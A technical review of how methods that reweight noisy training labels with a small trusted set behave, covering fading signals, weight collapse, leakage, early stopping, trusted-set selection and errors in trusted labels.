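### The signal fades as the trusted loss falls

Zhang and colleagues proved that a simplified form of reweighting passes through three phases. The simplified form uses two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the squared loss. Every pool example starts with weight ½, and the method clips each weight to between zero and one. The network initially outputs zero for every input. The outer step size η grows as the inner step size α shrinks, so the example weights change quickly while the model changes slowly.

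The weight of pool example i again changes in proportion to uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ, where uᵢ is the residual of the pool example, uⱼ is the residual of trusted example j, and K is the similarity between them. K is positive if a training step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. Every output starts at zero, so the residuals start at −yᵢ and −yⱼ, and each trusted example at first contributes yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). The theorem assumes that K is above some positive number γ for inputs of the same class and below −γ for inputs of different classes. Each trusted example, of either class, therefore adds at least γ at first if the pool label is correct and subtracts at least γ if it is wrong, because a wrong label reverses the sign of yᵢ.

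In the first phase, this difference drives the weights of correct labels to one and those of wrong labels to zero. It takes

T₁ = 1 + 1/(mηαγ) steps.

If ηαγ is 0.0001, T₁ is 11 steps with 1,000 trusted examples and 201 steps with 50. A smaller trusted set lengthens the phase because the update adds up the contributions of the trusted examples. If it averaged them, T₁ would not depend on m, and raising η as m shrinks has the same effect. Wrong labels influence the model until their weights reach zero, so the delay matters, but mainly when someone keeps step sizes tuned on a larger trusted set.

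In the second phase, the model learns only from correct labels. Its output on a mislabelled example moves towards the true label and away from the wrong one, so uᵢ grows in size. But the trusted residuals uⱼ shrink towards zero, and the signal shrinks with them.

The third phase begins when the trusted residuals are of order α + d^(−1/4), where d is the number of units in each layer. The update formula is approximate, with errors of about this size. They arise because the method evaluates the trusted gradient at the trial point instead of at the current model, and because K changes slightly during training. Once the errors exceed the signal, they can raise or lower an example's weight. But a mislabelled example already has weight zero, so errors can only raise its weight, and its large residual multiplies them.

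The theorem guarantees nothing in this phase, but it doesn't prove that filtering fails. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two classes of handwritten digits and found that the weights of mislabelled images drifted slowly to slightly above zero. They warn that this drift can still lead the model to fit the wrong labels.

The proof applies only to very wide networks, in which K hardly changes during training. This excludes networks that learn new features as they train, as ordinary image classifiers do. The class-separation assumption also excludes look-alikes, such as a truck that resembles an automobile from the front, although structured errors are most likely on those inputs. Under the same assumption, a single trusted example (m = 1) is enough to separate every correct pool label from every wrong one by the argument above. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how many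 trusted labels a real task needs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which all the similarities can be off by the same constant. The constant cancels if the trusted residuals add up to nearly zero, as they roughly do when the trusted set has equal numbers of examples from each class. Zhang and colleagues note that a small trusted set makes the direction of the update easier to disturb.

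### Replacing residuals with label agreement

Based on this analysis, Zhang and colleagues designed a feature-based method that skips the look-ahead step. For each pool image, it works as follows:

1. Take the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as features, and subtract the average features of the trusted set.
2. Compute the dot product of these features with those of every trusted image, and average the results by class. Subtract the second-highest class average from all the dot products, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average.
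3. Add up the dot products, counting those with trusted images of the same label as positive and the others as negative, with a smaller factor. Raise the weight if the total is positive and lower it if negative.

An image labelled "shirt" therefore gains weight if it looks most like the trusted shirts. The total depends on labels and features, not on residuals, so it does not vanish when the model fits the trusted set. But the features come from a network trained on the weak pool. If that network has learned to classify trucks as automobiles, the similarities may reflect the same error.

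Zhang and colleagues compared the method with Meta-Weight-Net, using 2,000 trusted images. They report Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy at its best and last epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 87.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
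| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 78.2% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 85.0% | 77.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 58.7% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 42.5% | 46.5% | 58.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 42.7% | 45.3% | 53.4% | 73.2% |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy after its best epoch, and on CIFAR-10 it ended below ordinary training. Either a fading signal or overfitting to the trusted set could cause this decline, and the results in the table don't distinguish between them. Fading can't explain the whole advantage of the feature-based method, which beat even Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch by 20 points under flip noise on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that the feature-based method compares images, while Meta-Weight-Net uses only their losses.

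The advantage over methods without a trusted set is less consistent. FINE, which selects examples using their features and needs no trusted labels, reached 87.3% on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, slightly more than the feature-based method. On CIFAR-100 with 40% flip noise, FINE reached 61.7%, 11.5 points less than the feature-based method. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, the feature-based method reached 85.6% and the best competing method reached 83.8%.

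All these results use 2,000 trusted images, or 20 per class on CIFAR-100. With 200 images, each class average would rest on two photographs.

### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Some methods make the weights sum to one, so an example can gain weight only if others lose it. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) reports that nearly all the weight can then end up on a few examples.

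Ivanova and Ablin demonstrated this with a small regression problem. The pool has 500 points in two clusters, each with its own linear relationship between input and target. The 100 trusted points all come from the first cluster, so the best weighting gives every point in that cluster equal weight and the other cluster none. When they refitted the model exactly after each change of weights, they came close to this weighting. When they updated the model and the weights together, only a few points kept any weight, and the fitted line was less accurate.

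The method multiplies each weight by exp(ηsᵢ) and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The score sᵢ measures how well the gradient of example i aligns with the trusted gradient. In the simplest case, the model's parameters don't change and every example's loss has the same curvature, so the scores are constant. After k steps, the ratio of two weights has changed by a factor of exp(kη(sᵢ − sⱼ)). If ηsᵢ exceeds ηsⱼ by only 0.01, the weight of example i relative to example j grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 1,000 steps. Two equally useful examples rarely have exactly the same score, so one ends up with almost all of their combined weight.

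This doesn't happen if the model adapts as fast as the weights change. As an example gains weight, the model fits it better, so its gradient shrinks and its score falls, which lets other examples catch up.

Ivanova and Ablin also proved a more general limit. If the weights converge while the model's parameters stay constant, then in general at most p weights are above zero, where p is the number of model parameters. The regression model has two parameters, so at most two of its 500 points can keep a weight above zero. In small simulations with three parameters, usually only one weight did. For a network with more parameters than pool examples, the limit allows every weight to stay above zero. The proofs also assume a strongly convex loss, so they do not establish how often the same collapse happens in deep networks.

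Adding trusted labels does not remove the cause of the degradation. The trusted set affects the update only through its average gradient, and the scores differ between examples no matter how accurate that average is.

The remedy is a slower outer learning rate. Ivanova and Ablin tested it on 8,000 handwritten digits, of which about 90% had wrong labels, with a linear classifier and 12,000 training steps. They varied the ratio of the outer learning rate to the inner one:

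- Below about 0.1, the weights hardly moved in the time available, and accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing.
- Between 0.1 and 100, the weights picked out the correct labels, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on the 800 or so correctly labelled images.
- Well above 100, the weights collapsed and accuracy fell. At the extreme, a single image had all the weight.

Training at a ratio of 0.1, at the slow end of the working range, took about 1,000 times as long as at 100. A user who wants both speed and safety has to find the highest ratio that still works, which is likely to differ between datasets.

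In another run of the regression, the weights passed through a useful stage before collapsing. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, they favoured the right cluster and were still spread over many points. A model fitted to those weights would have been accurate, but the model being trained caught up with the weights only after they had collapsed. Saving the weights at intervals and fitting a new model to each saved set could recover the useful stage. Choosing among the saved sets would require labels from outside the trusted set.

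The advice to slow the weights down seems to contradict the three-phase theorem, in which fast weights separate correct labels from wrong ones. The two results probably differ because they constrain the weights differently. Zhang and colleagues clip each weight separately, so the weight of every correct label can rise to one and stop there. When the weights must sum to one, some can grow only if others shrink, and this continues until few examples have any weight left. The case for a low outer rate is therefore stronger for methods that use the second constraint, such as the one Xiao and colleagues apply to language-model fine-tuning. Comparing the two constraints directly at the same learning rates would test this explanation.

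### Leakage from the trusted set into the model

Most practical methods use a *warm start*, meaning that the model continues from its current parameters after each change of weights. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) found that a warm-started model can absorb a lot of information about the trusted set even when there are very few outer parameters.

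Most of the experiments use dataset distillation, which tries to replace a large dataset with a few artificial training examples. These examples are the outer parameters, and the outer level adjusts them so that a model trained only on them performs well on the original data. The original data acts as the trusted set because it affects the model only through the outer parameters.

In one test, the original points formed two concentric rings, one for each class, and the outer level learned one artificial point per class. Two points are too few to describe a ring, and new networks trained on the final pair or on earlier pairs drew poor boundaries. But the warm-started network separated the rings almost as well as one trained on the original data. The artificial points had traced out the boundary as they moved during training, and the network had retained what it learned from their earlier positions.

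Vicol and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 handwritten digits and a linear classifier. The outer level could adjust one artificial image and ten label scores, 794 numbers in total. The warm-started classifier reached 90.8% accuracy on the original digits. A new classifier trained on the final artificial image reached only 12.9%. When they restarted the classifier from scratch after every outer update, it reached 30.7%, which is about the limit for a single training image.

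The memory comes from having more parameters than the training data can determine. Many models fit the current data equally well, and gradient descent tends to move to a nearby one, so the model can fit new data and still keep some of what it learned from the old. This cannot happen if the inner loss is strongly convex and training reaches the minimum before each outer update, because such a loss has only one minimum.

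Another experiment is closer to label correction. The pool held 50 digits, and the outer level used a validation set to tune a linear transformation of the input images. Validation accuracy was 92.8% with a warm start and 84.9% with restarts, but 9.2% with the final transformation and a new model. Because the outer level used the validation labels, the 92.8% may overstate accuracy on new images.

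Vicol and colleagues did not test example weights. Leakage through weights may be slower, because weights can only change how much existing pool examples count, while an artificial image can become anything. Still, the experiments weaken the argument that a small weighting network is safe because it has few parameters. Meta-Weight-Net's roughly 300 parameters limit what one weighting can express, but a training run applies thousands of weightings in succession.

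If the trusted set is large and correct, leakage gives the model useful information. With 200 trusted labels, the model may instead memorize them, including any that are wrong.

A simple check is to freeze the final weights, use them to train a new model from scratch, and compare the two models on labels outside the trusted set. If the new model does much worse, the correction depended on the sequence of weights during training rather than the final ones. The check also reveals a collapse in the weights, which a warm start can hide. In Ivanova and Ablin's experiment, when a single digit had all the weight, the classifier was still much better than one trained on that digit alone because it had learned from the other digits earlier.

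### Early stopping and the long run

Even weights that stay informative may stop mattering if training goes on long enough. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that many reweighting methods end up with the same model as ordinary training, which is technically called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than pool examples. Each pool example can move the parameters only along its own input vector xᵢ, and its weight affects only how far they move. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus some linear combination of the input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must reach that combination, so it fits the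 wrong labels along with the right ones.

Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks. They also showed that a little weight decay does not help, because a model that still fits the training labels almost perfectly stays close to an ordinarily trained one. Only a penalty strong enough to raise the training error changes the model substantially. When the pool contains wrong labels, a higher training error is desirable, since a good model should disagree with those labels.

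The proof's main condition is that every weight settles above zero. Exact filtering avoids the problem because an example with weight zero has no effect on the model. A small weight only delays memorization. For an example that shares nothing with the others, a weight of 0.01 makes fitting its label take about 100 times as long. This is why even a small drift in the third phase matters. Sigmoid weights, as in Meta-Weight-Net, can come very close to zero but never reach it.

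A delay is still useful if training stops in time. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed this for class imbalance in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, using fixed weights that favour the rarer classes. They trained a network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70.

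In a simplified model, they calculated how much longer the last distinction takes to learn than the first. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long as the first without weights and at most √2 (about 1.41) times as long with them, whatever the value of R. For R = 10, the ratios are 3.2 without weights and 1.1 with them. Training reaches the same solution either way. Their analysis does not cover wrong labels, but low weights should similarly widen the interval between learning the correct labels and memorizing the wrong ones.

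That interval is hard to find. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that test error is very low if training stops before the model fits the wrong labels. At that point, a loss threshold of log 2, or about 0.69, perfectly separates the correct labels from the wrong ones. The paper recommends stopping when validation accuracy peaks. With 200 held-out labels and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect Meta-Weight-Net's 11-point decline under 50% uniform noise but too large to locate the best epoch exactly.

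*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces Label Wave, a way to choose the stopping point without using trusted labels. After each epoch, Label Wave counts the pool examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled examples. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and returns the model from the epoch where the smoothed count reaches its first minimum.

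In reweighting, changes in the weights can also alter predictions, so the minimum may be harder to see. Structured errors are also a problem because a network can learn a consistent confusion between trucks and automobiles as early as any other pattern, before the count starts to rise.

Early stopping also improves ordinary training, so a fair comparison applies it to both the corrected and the uncorrected model. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of real changes in data distribution on which reweighting brought no significant improvement, even with early stopping. The evidence is somewhat better for label correction with a trusted set, which those benchmarks did not test. In the background-flip experiment by Ren and colleagues, reweighting did slightly better than the simpler method of stopping early and then training briefly on the clean images.

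## How results change with the size and choice of trusted examples

In theory, overfitting does less damage as the trusted set grows. Finding out how many labels are enough in practice takes experiments, but most published comparisons use a single trusted-set size. In 2019, for example, Shu and colleagues gave every correction method 1,000 randomly chosen clean images and varied the noise instead. On CIFAR-100, raising uniform noise from 40% to 60% lowered Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy by 9.0 percentage points and Gold Loss Correction's by 10.5. When the pool had no wrong labels, correction reduced accuracy from about 80% with ordinary training to 78.8% with Meta-Weight-Net, 73.8% with Gold Loss Correction and 73.0% with a separate weight for each example.

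### From ten trusted images to a hundred

Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the trusted set in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*, using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with 40% structured label noise. They gave 1, 5 or 10 clean images per class to Distill, an earlier method that reweights examples and rewrites labels. Their own method, INOLML, picks trusted sets of the same sizes from the training images and needs no human labels.

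| Trusted images | Distill, small network | INOLML, small network | Distill, large network | INOLML, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.8 ± 2.9% | 86.8 ± 0.9% | 93.2 ± 0.2% | 93.6 ± 0.3% |
| 50 | 86.7 ± 0.5% | 89.3 ± 0.2% | 94.5 ± 0.2% | 94.1 ± 0.1% |
| 100 | 88.6 ± 0.7% | 89.8 ± 0.3% | 94.9 ± 0.1% | 94.2 ± 0.1% |

With the small network, going from 10 to 50 clean images raised Distill's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and cut the spread to about a sixth. The next 50 images added only 1.9 points. With the large network, going from 10 to 100 images added 1.7 points. One possible reason is that much of Distill's training signal comes from outside the trusted set. For example, its loss penalizes predictions that change when an image is slightly altered, and a large network may benefit more from this. The number of trusted labels a task needs therefore depends on the model and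 the rest of the training method as well as on the noise.

With ten images and the small network, INOLML's trusted set beat a random clean one by 10 points, even though some of INOLML's labels may have been wrong. The choice of examples evidently mattered a great deal at this size.

### Choosing which examples to label

*Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* (Wu, Stein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how the choice of trusted examples affects accuracy, using 1,000 points in four clusters, one at each corner of a square. Almost all the points in the upper two clusters are green, and almost all in the lower two are red. Wu and colleagues trained on 600 of the points after flipping 60% of their labels, and gave the reweighting method six correctly labelled points. The model classified 56.3% of the test points correctly when those six were picked at random, and 92.0% when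 Wu and colleagues' approach chose them. These figures come from a caption, and the paper's introduction gives 62.9% and 87.1% for what seems to be the same comparison.

With 60% of the labels flipped between two colours, most green points carry the label "red". A model trained on the pool alone would therefore learn the colours the wrong way round, and only the trusted points can correct it. But if every trusted point is equally likely to come from any of the four corner clusters, six random points have a 62% chance of missing at least one cluster, compared with 1.3% for 20 points. The caption shows only one random draw, so the experiment does not measure how often such a draw fails.

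A trusted set is of little use if its gradients have dot products near zero with those of the pool, because the weights then hardly move. Wu and colleagues therefore look for the trusted set that moves the weights furthest in either direction:

choose m examples to maximize Σᵢ | Σⱼ Gᵢ · Gⱼ |

Here i runs over the pool, j runs over the trusted set, and G joins together an example's gradients from several moments in training. There are far too many possible sets to try them all. Wu and colleagues simplify the problem by adding up the absolute values of the separate dot products, which turns it into a form of clustering:

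1. Run the correction with a few random trusted examples and save the model at intervals.
2. Compute each pool example's gradients from the saved models, and group examples whose gradients point in similar directions.
3. Ask a person to label the example nearest the centre of each group, then run the correction again with these labels.

The full gradient depends on the correct label, which is unknown until step 3. The method therefore drops the part of the gradient that involves the label and clusters the rest, which depends on the image's features and the model's predictions. One version uses only the network's last layer and takes about three minutes, while the other samples several layers and takes 2.5 hours.

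The simplification is exact when all of a pool example's dot products have the same sign. If the terms of one sign outweigh the others by a factor of D, the original sum is at least (D − 1)/(D + 1) of the simplified one. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, D was at least 4.4 for 95% of the examples checked, which gives a lower bound of 0.63. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding D was 1.4, and the bound falls to 0.17. The theory therefore offers little support for the method on CIFAR-100, where it has to be judged by its results.

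Wu and colleagues tested it with 60% noise and replaced the noisy labels of the chosen images with the true ones. In their structured noise, every mislabelled image of a class gets the same wrong label, so wrong labels outnumber right ones. The label counts below include the random examples from step 1.

| Dataset and noise | Trusted labels | Ordinary training | Random choice | Last-layer clustering | Several-layer clustering |
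|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, structured | 20 | 51.7% | 85.7 ± 0.9% | 93.0 ± 1.0% | 94.3 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 50 | 77.7% | 73.6 ± 0.4% | 80.2 ± 0.3% | 80.4 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, structured | 50 | 40.2% | 76.0 ± 2.0% | 79.2 ± 0.6% | 80.9 ± 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 200 | 43.6% | 42.3 ± 4.7% | 49.6 ± 0.5% | 50.9 ± 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, structured | 200 | 27.2% | 45.3 ± 1.7% | 50.6 ± 1.5% | 53.1 ± 1.3% |

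Under structured noise, even a random trusted set helped a lot, because nothing in the pool indicated which label was right. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the correct label was still the most common one in each class, and correcting with 50 random images was worse than not correcting. The slower clustering method beat random choice by 5 to 9 points throughout. Its lead over the best existing selection method was smaller on CIFAR-10, at about two points. With real human errors on CIFAR-100, the new methods were only slightly better than the best existing one. On CIFAR-10, human errors did so little harm that no method helped much.

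Picking the images the model is least sure about, a standard way to reduce labelling, worked badly here. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise it gave 36.7%, less than picking images at random. Uncertain images may resemble little else in the pool, in which case their labels affect few weights.

The choice of trusted examples seems to matter less as the set grows. On CIFAR-10 with structured noise, Wu and colleagues added trusted images ten at a time. With 20 labels, last-layer clustering reached 79.0%, against 66.2% for choosing the images the model was most certain about. With 50 labels, the two methods were nearly equal, at 81.8% and 81.6%. More labels did not always help, as another selection method fell from 68.6% with 30 labels to 60.6% with 40. Wu and colleagues report no spread for these results. Selecting by certainty in a single round averaged 70.8% with a spread of 5 points, so that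 method's 81.6% with 50 labels could be partly luck.

Hoang and colleagues found that a selection rule can fail badly if it ignores coverage. Their first rule chose the examples with the largest total influence on the pool's weights, so it could pick many examples from the same region of feature space. With the small network, it reached 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% structured noise. A second rule, which reached 89.3%, scores each pool image only by its best match in the trusted set, so another trusted image from a region already covered adds little. Both rules take their labels from the pool, so the first may also have picked more wrong labels.

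### Balanced and unbalanced sets

The effect of coverage is easier to isolate in a method that fits nothing to its trusted examples. *SAGE*, by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), is a method for removing poisoned images from a training set. The poisons are ordinary-looking images with correct labels, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the trained model misclassifies a chosen target. A person first verifies a few images as clean or poisoned. SAGE then compares every other image with them, using features from a network trained on a separate dataset:

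poison score = Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, vⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each class and two poisons, 22 in all, for a pool of 50,000 images with 500 poisons. On three attacks that each target a single test image, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average. Han and colleagues also tested sets whose clean images were drawn at random regardless of class. With these sets, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images by mistake, compared with about 180 to 220 when the classes were balanced, and it needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find a similar number of the remaining poisons.

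A calculation with τ = 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, shows why a missing class does so much harm. Suppose a clean truck has a similarity of 0.2 to both verified poisons. If none of the 20 verified clean images is a truck and all have a similarity of zero to it, its score is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If two of the 20 are trucks with a similarity of 0.5, the score drops to 0.02. A random set of 20 images leaves out at least one of ten equally common classes 79% of the time, and every clean image of a missing class is at risk of removal.

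The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the main results for the same attacks, SAGE removed about 350 to 500 clean images with the standard balanced set, compared with 180 to 220 in this comparison, and Han and colleagues do not explain the difference. The comparison they describe also varies the number of poisons, not the number of clean images, so it does not directly test their conclusion that balance matters more than the number of verified examples.

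The same weakness probably affects reweighting, where each pool example also gets its weight mainly from similar trusted examples. Balancing a trusted set takes extra work because nobody knows an image's class before labelling it. An annotator who wants two images from each of ten classes usually has to label more than 20, and many more if some classes are rare.

### Learning when to trust a weak language model

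Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust network to filter a weak language model's answers. The network takes the model's last-layer activations at the end of each answer and outputs a score between zero and one. For the general-knowledge tests, they trained it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with about 100,000 labelled examples. The strong results on those tests therefore do not show that a few hundred labels would be enough.

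Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the number of labels only on chess puzzles, where the weak model has to find the best move. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Labelled puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

Even 100 labels produce a useful score, and each tenfold increase improves it further. The experiment does not measure how much the score varies across different draws of the puzzles, or how accurate a strong model would be if trained on the answers each trust network selects.

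The paper reports no test of how wrong labels in the labelled set affect results, though its chess answers were imperfect. The trust network approved some moves that did not match the official answer, and the chess program Stockfish rated many of these as stronger. The labels used to train the network probably contained similar errors.

The choice of questions mattered as much as their number. On five other sets of multiple-choice questions, a trust network trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92. Networks trained on each test's own smaller labelled set, typically 1,000 to 10,000 questions, averaged 0.82, so many labels from a related task were better than fewer from the task itself. A network trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

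Labels are also needed to decide how high a score must be before an answer is kept. Uzunoğlu and colleagues wanted at most 10% of the kept answers to be wrong, and used 3,000 labelled puzzles to find a suitable cut-off. For each possible cut-off, they calculated

upper limit = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2k)

where k is the number of labelled puzzles above the cut-off and δ, the accepted risk that the limit is too low, is 0.1. The chosen cut-off kept about 16% of the answers, so k was about 470 and the safety margin was 5 percentage points. With 300 labelled puzzles, k would be about 47 and the margin 16 points, so no result at that cut-off could meet the 10% target. Even 3,000 puzzles were too few once they allowed for having compared thousands of cut-offs, since the lowest limit was then 15%.

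### Why averages hide the risk

A user normally has one trusted set, so an average over many sets can be misleading. Suppose a correction reaches 85% accuracy with 90% of random sets and 55% with the other 10%. The average is 82%, only three points below the usual result. An experiment with five random sets has a 59% chance of including no bad set, in which case its average would be high and its spread small. With 30 sets, that chance falls to 4%.

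Many reported spreads do not clearly cover the risk of an unlucky draw of trusted examples. Shu and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with new starting values for the network and new label noise, but do not mention drawing new trusted images. Neither Hoang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues define their spreads in the main text. The larger spreads in their smallest or randomly chosen sets are consistent with unlucky draws, but other random factors could also contribute.

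Averages can also hide failures on small groups of images. On MNIST with 80% noise, Wu and colleagues checked how well the learned weights separated correct pool labels from wrong ones. With random trusted images, the AUC was 0.92 over the whole pool but only 0.59 for the 1,000 images nearest the boundary between classes. Choosing the trusted images by clustering raised the second figure to between 0.78 and 0.85. Rare failures can also be confined to one class. If 1,000 random images represent 100 equally common classes, each class has ten on average, but about one class will have three or fewer. If accuracy on that class dropped from 70% to zero, overall test accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points.

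A fair test of sensitivity to the trusted set could work as follows:

1. Draw about 30 trusted sets in the way that a user would, and enlarge each one in steps, for example from 10 images to 50 and then 100.
2. Run every method on the same sets with the same noisy pool and starting values. Repeat a few runs with new starting values to measure how much variation comes from elsewhere.
3. Compare each result with ordinary training and with fine-tuning on the same trusted labels.
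4. Report the mean, the worst result, the accuracy of the worst class, and how often the correction did worse than ordinary training.
5. Count all the trusted labels used, including any for tuning, early stopping or a warm-up run.

The main obstacle is computing time. Hoang and colleagues report that Distill takes about 5 hours to train the small network and 29 hours to train the large one on a single graphics processor. Testing thirty sets at each of three sizes would take 450 hours for the small network and 2,610 for the large one, not counting comparisons with other methods. A faster first step would be to test only the smallest size, where the choice of examples has the largest effect.

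## Wrong labels in the trusted set

Even a large, well-balanced trusted set leads to a bad correction if enough of its labels are wrong. Annotators misread guidelines, click the wrong button and guess at blurred photographs. The harm depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### Random flips

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, random errors at a rate of ε multiply the expected trusted signal by 1 − 2ε at the start of training, as in the example with three trusted labels. After averaging over m trusted examples, the unrelated variation between images is proportional to 1/√m, so restoring the original ratio of signal to variation takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

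| Trusted error rate (ε) | Remaining signal (1 − 2ε) | Labels that match 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 123 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 156 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 278 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 625 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 2,500 |

Random errors therefore do little harm at rates up to about 10%. But with the squared loss, the factor 1 − 2ε is exact only at the start. Suppose the true label is +1 and the model outputs f. A correct trusted label has the residual f − 1 and a wrong one has f + 1, so the average residual is f − (1 − 2ε). The signal vanishes when f reaches 1 − 2ε and reverses beyond it. With 5% of the labels wrong, this happens at f = 0.9, where the residual of one wrong label is as large as those of 19 correct ones combined.

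Zhang and colleagues found that the signal from a clean trusted set fades as the model fits that set. If some of the trusted labels are wrong, the residuals of the correct labels shrink while those of the wrong labels grow. A slightly noisy trusted set can therefore sort the pool well early in training but later raise the weights of mislabelled examples.

### Clustered errors

Suppose that 6 of 100 trusted photographs have wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly, the signal at the start is 0.88 of its full strength everywhere. If all six are instead in one group of ten similar photographs, such as trucks seen from the front, the error rate in that group is 60% and its signal is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Pool photographs of front-on trucks then lose weight if their labels are correct and gain weight if they are labelled "automobile", even though 94% of the trusted labels are right.

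Random labelling mistakes almost never cluster in one small group. If six errors were scattered at random over 100 photographs, all six would land in a given group of ten about once in 5.7 million cases. Errors with a shared cause cluster easily, for example when a guideline is ambiguous or when an annotator confuses two classes and labels a whole batch. An attacker can also create a cluster on purpose.

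The factor of −0.2 describes only the group's own influence. The other 90 trusted photographs also affect its weights if the network treats them as similar to the group. The group's ten photographs contribute −2 units in total, which the other 90 could cancel even if each were only 1/45 as similar to the group as its members are to one another. But the trusted automobiles can add to the error instead, because a truck seen from the front can look more like them than like other trucks.

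The error rate therefore has to be low enough for every kind of input. For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states one such condition, ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input x, where ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are the probabilities that a positive and a negative example get the wrong label. Under this condition, the noisy label remains informative at each input, rather than only agreeing with the true label on average.

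Reweighting can fail even when the labels are informative. Suppose annotators call 60% of front-on trucks automobiles but never call an automobile a truck. The two error rates sum to only 0.6, and anything labelled "truck" is a truck. But most front-on trucks have the wrong label, so their average gradient points the wrong way. A method given the error rates could use the information in these labels, but averaging gradients does not.

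### A loss that keeps the signal's direction

The reversal during training depends on the loss function used for the trusted set. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) proved that some losses prevent the reversal when the errors are uniform.

Let p be the model's probabilities for the c classes, and ℓ(k, p) the loss if the label is class k. A loss is *symmetric* if its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction:

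Σₖ ℓ(k, p) = constant

Mean absolute error (MAE) has this property. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is one for the labelled class and zero for the others. If the labelled class is y and its predicted probability is p_y, the loss is 2(1 − p_y). The predicted probabilities sum to one, so the losses for all c possible labels always sum to 2c − 2.

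Now suppose that, with probability r, a class drawn at random from all c classes replaces the trusted label. The proof has three steps:

1. The label remains y with probability 1 − r and otherwise becomes each class with equal probability. The expected gradient is therefore (1 − r) ∇ℓ(y, p) + (r/c) Σₖ ∇ℓ(k, p).
2. The sum in the second term is the gradient of Σₖ ℓ(k, p). That is a constant, so its gradient is zero.
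3. Only (1 − r) ∇ℓ(y, p) remains. Averaging over the trusted examples shows that the expected trusted gradient is 1 − r times the clean one.

The change in each pool weight, ηα(ḡ · gᵢ), is linear in the trusted gradient ḡ, so all the expected changes shrink by the same factor and none reverses. This holds for any kind of noise in the pool and any loss used to train on it, because both affect only gᵢ.

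A random draw sometimes picks the right class, so the trusted error rate is ε = r(c − 1)/c. In terms of ε, the remaining signal is 1 − εc/(c − 1). For two classes, the signal is again 1 − 2ε, but this formula now holds throughout training. For 100 classes, the signal stays positive until 99% of the labels are wrong.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p_y. Its sum over all labels is not constant and is smallest when every class has the same probability, so the second term in step 1 pushes the model towards equal probabilities. This balances the pull of the correct labels when the true class has probability p_y = 1 − ε, which is 41% on CIFAR-100 with r = 0.6. Above that, the noisy trusted set pushes the model to be less confident in the true class.

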